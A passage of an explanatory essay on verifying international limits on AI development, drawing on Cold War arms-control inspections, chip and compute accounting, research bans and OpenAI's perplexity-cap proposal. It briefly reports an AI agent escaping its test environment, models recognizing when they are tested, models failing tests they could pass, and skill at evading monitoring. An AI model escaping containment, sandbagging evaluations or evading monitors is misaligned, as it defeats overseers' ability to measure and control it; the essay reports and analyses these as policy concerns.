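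That could change quickly. The restrictions of November 2026 leave China with fewer foreign chips and fewer American models to copy, so it now depends mainly on Huawei's chips and its own methods to keep up. Many people in American laboratories already believe that AI able to improve itself would give its owner a runaway advantage. If Beijing comes to believe this too, it would have a strong reason to race for better algorithms.

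## Could each side check the other's chips and training runs?

A government that limits its own AI will want to know whether its rival is keeping to the same limit. In the Cold War, each side could check the other's missiles because they were large and easy to count. A few known factories assembled them, silos stayed in place for decades, and each side could watch the other's long-range test flights. A large AI training run also needs a recognizable kind of building, full of chips and drawing a lot of electricity, but observers outside can't see what the chips are computing.

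### How inspectors counted missiles

Each side checked compliance with the 1972 agreements on missiles using its own satellites and radar, without inspectors. As the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and radar or hide its forces from them. SALT II made satellite monitoring easier by requiring, for example, that two similar kinds of bomber look different from outside if it set different limits for them.

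Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. Each government first declared where its missiles were and how many it had. According to the State Department (2001), the Soviet side declared 133 sites and the American side 31. Inspectors then checked the declarations, and the Federation of American Scientists counts 114 American inspections covering 129 Soviet sites in the first 60 days. Other teams confirmed the destruction of 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles and the closure of the bases. Each side could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

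The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and a factory at Votkinsk in Russia made both. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore watched the factory around the clock, while a Soviet team did the same at a plant in Utah. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two missiles as identical on the outside. Inspectors could still tell them apart with a neutron detector because their warheads differed.

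START I applied these methods to long-range missiles in 1991, with twelve types of inspection. Each year a side could make up to 15 visits to check updated declarations or investigate suspect sites, 10 to count the warheads on missiles, and 3 to sites that the other side had declared closed. The Soviet Union also had to accept permanent inspectors where it assembled mobile missiles. To win Soviet agreement, the United States classed its own Peacekeeper missile as mobile, which opened an American plant to permanent inspectors too.

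Every mobile missile had a serial number. Its owner had to give at least 24 hours' notice before moving it to another base and report its arrival within 48 hours. An undeclared missile would therefore have risked discovery whenever it entered a declared base. Both sides also broadcast the measurements from nearly all their missile tests without encryption, so the other side could work out how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it released.

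New START had a simpler system. By October of its second year, the United States had used 14 of its 18 yearly inspections and Russia had used 12, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The visits stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. American intelligence still judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* attributes this assessment to remote monitoring alone.

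American officials wanted to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, so they needed to know exactly what counted as a violation. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads without defining which warheads counted, so neither could have verified the other's total even with good intelligence. An AI agreement would likewise have to define a training run so that each side could count the other's.

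### Why states refuse to be inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspections because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Many people assume instead that arms control is rare because states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

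Their mathematical model has one state that is tempted to arm and another that watches it. Suppose that the second state relies on satellites and spies. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, a deal can hold if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

*λ* is the chance that cheating produces the new weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is what the cheater gains from the weapon compared with having no deal, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward for complying that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

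Suppose, for illustration, that *λ* is 10 percent, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. The deal holds if the watching state has at least a one-in-three chance of detecting an attempt. If the weapon is worth 200, that chance must be at least about 89 percent. Above 220, even certain detection isn't enough, because the attempt might succeed before anyone can respond. If AI is as valuable as Tan expects, better monitoring alone may not be enough to sustain an agreement.

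When satellites and spies can't verify an agreement, states need inspectors, but the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes any access that is enough to detect cheating also reveals too much. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow their construction. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making military aircraft, so verification would have required inspectors, and Britain didn't want foreigners to learn how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

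Refusing inspection can also make a state look guilty. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes but kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of his security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and inspectors would have learned how he was guarded. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

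In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. The two sides settled for more limited access, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

The worst case of this trade-off is Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and are widely used. They tested the idea on 24 kinds of military technology. Countries reached no agreement on almost all of those in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology stayed out of the dead zone because only specialized sites use it.

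*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on AI verification, contrasts missile silos with the fermenters that can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI chips fall somewhere between the two. A cluster of chips is a large industrial installation, but it may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at the same time. Counting the chips resembles a nuclear inspection, but examining what they compute is much closer to the dead zone. Two governments could perhaps use satellites to check a cap on the number of very large data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the SALT limits. Checking a rule about training runs would require people or devices inside the data centres.

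### The nuclear record as a guide

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at how well verification has worked in nuclear non-proliferation agreements, American-Russian arms limits and test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging, although any undiscovered violations would be missing from the record.

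IAEA nuclear inspectors used to concentrate on the sites that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb before 1991 despite the inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably. Inspectors looking for AI violations would face the same problem if they visited only the data centres on an official list.

Baker concludes that the main foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as those of nuclear verification. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even disclosed where their missile bases were, so states might also agree to disclose where their data centres are. Baker also roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. But governments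 currently treat AI as a lower security priority than nuclear weapons and may not tolerate the same intrusion.

The conclusion also depends on two preparations. Engineers need to develop secure, affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing the data and software on them. Governments need to set up a limited inspection system that they can extend quickly if they later want a stronger one, much as the superpowers allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Export controls might provide the limited system. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that methods for finding smuggled chips could be tested under these controls before states need them for a treaty. Some of these methods, such as video inspections of data centres, are fairly well established.

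### Designs for checking AI

The most detailed designs are in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper. Both sets of designs are meant to work even if a government is trying to cheat.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Each state would declare what it had, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and set up cameras so that none left unnoticed. New chips would be tracked from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need.

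Checking what the chips do is harder. One method, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is for each data centre to record its work and for inspectors to verify enough of the record to show that the unverified chip time is too short for a violation. If a site could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months and inspectors confirmed the records for 90 percent of its chip time, at most 10²⁵ operations would remain unexplained.

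Inspectors could check the records by repeating some of the work. The data centre would save the code, the data and copies of the model from different points in its training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces to see whether they got the recorded result. If a fraction *f* of the pieces is false and the inspectors rerun *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one false piece = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

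If 5 percent of a long record is false, rerunning 60 randomly chosen pieces gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false piece. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false piece, which nobody can yet guarantee. The same computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, and a cheater might write code and data specifically to pass the test. The reruns must also happen in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak their secrets, and none exists.

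Other evidence could come from the machines. Chips could log what they do, devices on the network cables could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could check whether the chips' electricity use matches the declared work. Each side would worry that the other had tampered with this equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. This method would provide raw evidence about known clusters, but finding hidden ones would require other methods.

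Inspectors might instead restrict what the chips can do together. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but answering a user's question produces only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. The groups could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

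Whistleblowers and interviews may reveal violations that technical monitoring doesn't detect. A large secret project needs many engineers, any of whom might report it or give inconsistent answers in an interview. Neither method needs new technology, but both depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal or frightened they are.

| Check | What it could establish | State of development |
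|---|---|---|
| Declarations and visits to data centres | How many chips a known site holds | Possible now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites or false records | Possible now, with uncertain results |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That a site can't efficiently join a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
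| Records kept by chips | What a chip has computed | Some security features exist, but not strong enough ones |
| Network devices and power sensors | Whether activity matches the records | Needs development and testing |
| Sampled reruns | Whether the records are true | Needs better tests and a data centre both sides trust |

Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research and development. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Inspection by people looks more promising. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't monitor continuously. But it cites a study by Brundage and colleagues, who judged that the strictest level of auditing, designed to catch active deception,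 was not yet feasible.

If governments needed an agreement before the better tools were ready, they could accept more intrusive inspections or a simpler rule. Confirming that a chip is switched off is much easier than finding out what it is computing, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off any hardware whose use inspectors can't verify. This would be costly, since the same chips also serve ordinary customers.

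### A worked example

Suppose that a treaty requires each side to declare every training run of 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the smallest such run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

The run would take 30,000 chips about 96 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, so the run would draw 30 megawatts and use about 70 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The developer could use fewer chips for longer, as the table shows.

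| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 megawatts |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 30 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1 megawatt |

Satellites would probably find the 30,000-chip site if nobody tried to hide it. A data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all the smaller ones. The sample was small, though, and intelligence agencies may do better. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for a serious inspection effort to examine them all. A site of 1,000 chips would be much harder to find but would need nearly eight years to finish the run.

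But a government that broke the treaty would presumably try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and the example falls within that range. Electricity records would help, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines and other industrial sites also draw a steady 10 megawatts or more.

Sales records offer a separate check. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. The run in the example needs 3 percent of that million. The AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5 percent of all chips. With today's stock, that would still leave about 300,000 chips missing, enough for ten such runs at once.

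How much a hidden training run matters depends on what the treaty limits. If declared laboratories may carry out much larger runs, a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations gives the cheater little advantage, and inspectors could miss it and still meet the Cold War standard. If the treaty bans all runs of that size because the resulting models are dangerous in themselves, missing even one could be disastrous. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed for a violation.

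Inspectors would also have little time to detect a training run. A battleship took years to build, so rivals could respond before it was finished. But an inspector who visited a data centre once a year could miss a 96-day run entirely. Daley points out that discovering a run after its developer has finished and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Large data centres would therefore need continuous monitoring, as the missile factory at Votkinsk did.

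### No agreed measurement, and too much exposed

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that AI can be verified the way missiles were. Arms control inspectors relied on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that experts on either side could check against an objective standard. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

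This objection is strong against a treaty on how dangerous a model may be, but weaker against a treaty on chips, because inspectors can count chips, measure electricity and record network traffic without understanding the model. But a measurable limit may not track the danger, just as SALT counted launchers while the number of warheads grew. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect verification of a technical rule doesn't show that the rule is the right one.

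Daley objects that monitoring can reveal too much. Records from a data centre might show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites support its armed forces and how a leading company organizes its research. AI makes this worse because the analysis that catches cheating can also extract secrets from records that looked harmless, including old ones that a rival has kept. A state that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival will then have more doubts and demand more access, which makes the first state more fearful. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

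A similar dispute arose in the 1963 test-ban talks. Earthquakes and underground nuclear tests can look alike on a seismograph, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than any finding from seismology. The dispute ended with a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

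Daley recommends designing AI monitoring so that it reveals only whether a country is complying and lets the inspected side check what the other has collected. The sensor at the missile factory worked this way. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in a few small test cases, but nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile government. Daley also wants American and Chinese experts to test equipment before their governments commit to negotiating positions. Scientists prepared the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban this way, but it took them two decades.

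Daley still considers large training runs worth monitoring for now, because they need so many chips and so much power and can leave evidence before the model is ready. He doesn't expect this to last. Some models gain new abilities when given more time to reason about a question, without any new training run for an inspector to find.

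## Can research and algorithms themselves be limited?

A complete count of both sides' chips would not show how capable their AI could become, because that also depends on the methods engineers use. Methods are much harder to limit than chips, because people can copy them for free and leave a laboratory with them memorized.

People can also discover the same method independently. In the early 1970s, mathematicians working for British intelligence found a way for two strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Their agency kept the discovery secret until 1997, but American academics had found and published the same ideas by 1977. A treaty against such research would have had to bind university mathematicians who didn't yet know the idea existed.

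Early tests of algorithms are also hard to detect. A long-range missile must fly thousands of kilometres in view of the other side's radar, but a laboratory can try out an idea on a few dozen chips, which looks like any other work from outside.

An idea is of little use until someone has shown that it works at full scale, because some methods bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson gives an example, with invented numbers, of a network design that uses only part of the network at a time. It cuts the computation needed by about a tenth in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by three quarters in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory restricted to small runs might try such a design and discard it.

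### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations because models of that size are dangerous. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, the computation needed for the same capability after *t* years is

10²⁶ ÷ *g*^*t*

At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the figure falls to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. A developer who once needed 30,000 chips for about three months would then need about 830 for the same time. The table also shows the slower, threefold rate from an earlier study.

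| Years from now | Operations needed (sixfold) | Chips (sixfold) | Operations needed (threefold) | Chips (threefold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 830 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 23 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 370 |

Satellites can find a site of 30,000 chips, but they start to miss data centres at roughly 10 megawatts. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the site needed for the same model would shrink below that size in about seven months. If they became three times more efficient each year, it would take a year.

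These figures probably overstate progress under a treaty. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, and it describes a period when laboratories could test their ideas on ever larger clusters. Under a cap they would learn more slowly. Some of the efficiency gains would also disappear at small scale. But even at half the threefold rate, a fixed cap would be much less restrictive by the end of a ten-year agreement.

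Governments could respond by lowering the cap. If methods improved sixfold a year, governments would have to divide the cap by six every year to hold capability constant, and after four years they would be policing clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard. They would also have to know how fast methods were improving, which is difficult when laboratories keep their best ones secret. The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods.

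### Multiple warheads and nuclear tests

The nearest Cold War parallel is the missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States began flight tests of these weapons in August 1968, more than a year before the SALT talks opened. In April 1970 the two governments exchanged proposals to ban them. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspection, but not production. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested such a weapon, offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. The American proposal would have prevented the Soviet Union from testing a technology that the United States had already tested, while the Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up.

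Neither government tried hard to resolve their disagreement. The American armed forces wanted the new warheads, partly to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence, and the Soviet armed forces wanted to match them. Verification was also a real obstacle, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. SALT I therefore did not limit multiple warheads. American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, and Soviet ones roughly tripled. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of multiple warheads would mean.

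SALT II negotiators partly made up for what satellites couldn't see by assuming the worst. Once a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. A compute treaty could likewise assume that every large cluster uses the best known methods and set its cap accordingly. This would account for published methods but not the secret ones that worry each side most, since AI developers, unlike missile designers, don't have to test in the open.

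Test bans limit quality less directly. They leave physicists free to think about new bombs but stop them from finding out whether the bombs work. A designer who can't test has to stay close to proven designs or accept doubt about whether a new one will work. How much a ban restrains designers depends on which tests it covers. The 1963 treaty left underground explosions legal, and both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. Even so, the United States had stopped testing in 1992, China stopped in 1996, and only North Korea is known to have tested between 1999 and 2025. American laboratories turned to supercomputer simulations and to experiments too small to start a chain reaction. A test ban also does little to prevent simple weapons, since they can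 work without testing. Nobody had tested the design of the American bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

Nuclear test bans are the most encouraging precedent for limiting AI methods, because verifying them didn't require inspecting ideas. A ban on large training runs would work in much the same way. But a nuclear test destroys the bomb, while a successful training run leaves the cheater with a finished model, so missing a single violation matters more. AI tests would also become harder to detect, because they get smaller as methods improve, whereas a nuclear explosion can't shrink below a certain size and seismographs have improved over the decades.

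### Biological weapons and encryption

Research on germs leaves fewer traces than a missile test. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification. It sets up no inspections, and it doesn't ban research, since work on a vaccine begins with the same organisms as work on a weapon.

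The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme in secret. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

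Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and negotiated for six years until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials thought that inspections would expose defence work and company secrets without catching a determined cheater, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. For AI, the case is a warning about any limit that depends on knowing what researchers are working on. Unlike Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, a secret AI programme would at least need chips, but it would need fewer of them each year.

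Encryption is an example of one government trying to restrict a method that other people can work out for themselves. For most of the 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Companies could generally sell abroad only versions with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days with borrowed computers.

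The export rules on encryption were hard to enforce. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program that spread worldwide over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan. A graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the First Amendment protected it, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold strong encryption products that American companies couldn't export. In January 2000 the government let companies export most commercial encryption after a technical review.

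While they lasted, the controls left many people outside the United States with weak encryption for years. But only some governments restricted encryption, and an agreement that included every leading state would not have that gap. Encryption also runs on any home computer, whereas frontier AI still needs a large cluster. If the table above is roughly right, this difference will shrink within a few years.

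### Controls that governments have already imposed

Governments have controlled AI methods and models, but so far each has acted alone. In August 2020 China added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including methods for recommending content to users based on their data. Transferring them abroad requires a licence. The Trump administration was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, whose main asset is such an algorithm, and the change gave Beijing a say in any sale. When the two governments outlined a settlement in September 2025, a Chinese official said that it included a licence to use the algorithm.

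In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models with published weights, and unpublished models weaker than the best published one. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The fixed threshold would have missed increasingly capable models as methods improved.

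Both cases show that a state can define an algorithm or a model well enough to write it into law, although neither rule stopped anyone from improving a method. These rules were easier than a treaty would be, because each government was keeping its own companies' technology from foreigners and could rely on courts and customs officers at home.

### A draft ban on research

The most developed proposal for limiting research is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban some research and prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American rule. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but nobody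 could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The research ban would cover work that brings superintelligence closer, mainly better algorithms for general-purpose AI, and work that makes the treaty harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

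MIRI grants that restricting research is normally a bad idea but gives several reasons to restrict AI research. Methods improve steadily, and the draft assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Methods can also improve in jumps, which might come without warning. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Finally, someone might find a different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips, which would make chip controls useless.

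The draft's own numbers show how much depends on the research ban. It would let anyone keep up to 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, such a cluster would take about five years to carry out a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

If methods improved sixfold a year for two years, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 50 days, compared with about 200 days at the draft's threefold rate. So unless the ban slowed progress in methods, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall almost at once.

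The draft relies mostly on people to verify compliance. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to track. Intelligence agencies would watch for secret projects, inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers would have a way to report violations. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only methods from an approved list, since any unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

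The approved list is the strongest part of the design. Earlier agreements banned specific weapons, and states found versions that the wording didn't cover, as Germany did when it released gas from canisters at Ypres. A list of permitted methods leaves no such gap. It would stop a cheater from using a secret method in a monitored data centre, but not from developing the method on unmonitored chips and saving it for later.

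Tracking people looks less reliable. The Soviet biological weapons programme was about as large as the research community in MIRI's estimate, and it stayed secret for more than fifteen years in a country where informants risked their lives. AI researchers travel and publish more than Soviet weapons scientists did, so sudden silence from a well-known group might reveal a secret project. But researchers at American companies already keep their best work secret for commercial reasons. Tracking researchers will also become less useful as AI does more of the work, because inspectors can't rely on an AI system to report a violation out of conscience. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. MIRI would ideally stop development before AI can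 do much of its own research, and by late 2026 that point was at least close.

Keeping the ban narrow may also be impossible. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was about translating between languages, a narrow application of the kind the draft is meant to protect. Nobody reading it at the time could have been sure that it would lead to systems like ChatGPT. Officials would have to choose between a broad ban that covered much harmless work and a narrow one that missed the next advance like the transformer.

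MIRI cites restrictions on nuclear research and its publication as a precedent. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar details. The secrecy laws have still kept many engineering details out of print for decades, partly because few people outside government have any use for them. By contrast, AI methods are worth billions of dollars to private companies.

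### Limits on what a model can do

Governments could instead limit how capable a model may be, regardless of the chips and methods used to build it. Such a limit wouldn't loosen as methods improved, because a better method would only bring a laboratory to the limit sooner. It would require a reliable measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested one in November 2026.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to judge models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training. A model reads a passage one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next piece a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over *N* pieces

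loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a half has a perplexity of 2. Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction, so developers should agree on limits not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting more transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

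OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each step. They argue that without shared rules cautious laboratories fall behind, and say that OpenAI lost ground to competitors in September when it paused work on its strongest models after an agent escaped its test environment. Their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

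In a reply on December 4, Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thought perplexity alone would be a poor limit, mainly because it misses reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good answers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

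Mowshowitz found an even larger gap in OpenAI's published data. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity, so nearly all of the company's progress between them came from post-training. A cap set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have stopped hardly any of that progress. Perplexity has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so such a cap would restrain more now than it would have then.

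Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily evade the limit by changing the training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones, such as training a model to predict several words at once, would be harder to tell from honest experiments.

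Other tests of capability share perplexity's weakness. A developer can't easily make a model pass a test that is beyond its ability, but a model can fail a test it is able to pass. Tests are therefore better at proving that a model has an ability than at proving that it lacks one, and a limit on capability requires proof that the ability is lacking. Pachocki himself expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

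Kaplan also fears that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns its rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its skill at avoiding monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

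A smaller problem is that perplexity scores from different companies aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per piece. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage, one that splits it into 1,300 pieces averages about 0.77 per piece, and one that splits it into 1,800 averages about 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this effect. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a common set of texts for everyone.

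OpenAI made its proposal to other laboratories, not to foreign governments. Between states, one advantage of a measure like perplexity would be that inspectors could run a rival's model on texts it had never seen and get a single number without learning how the rival trained it, much like the missile-factory sensor under the INF Treaty. But they could test only the models that the rival showed them. They would still need to account for the chips to know that there were no other models, and to look inside the training process to rule out the tricks that worry Kaplan.

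### Slowing research without banning it

A capability limit also doesn't stop laboratories from finding better methods and saving them for later, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If methods kept improving sixfold a year during a two-year limit, the first laboratory to break it could train as though it had 36 times as many chips. That figure is probably too high, since nobody could have tested the methods at full scale, but even a much smaller overhang would make breaking the limit more tempting. A country outside the agreement could also get the unused methods through theft or leaks. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit because it would gain time and governments could lift it gradually, but they would favour it much more if it also held back the methods.

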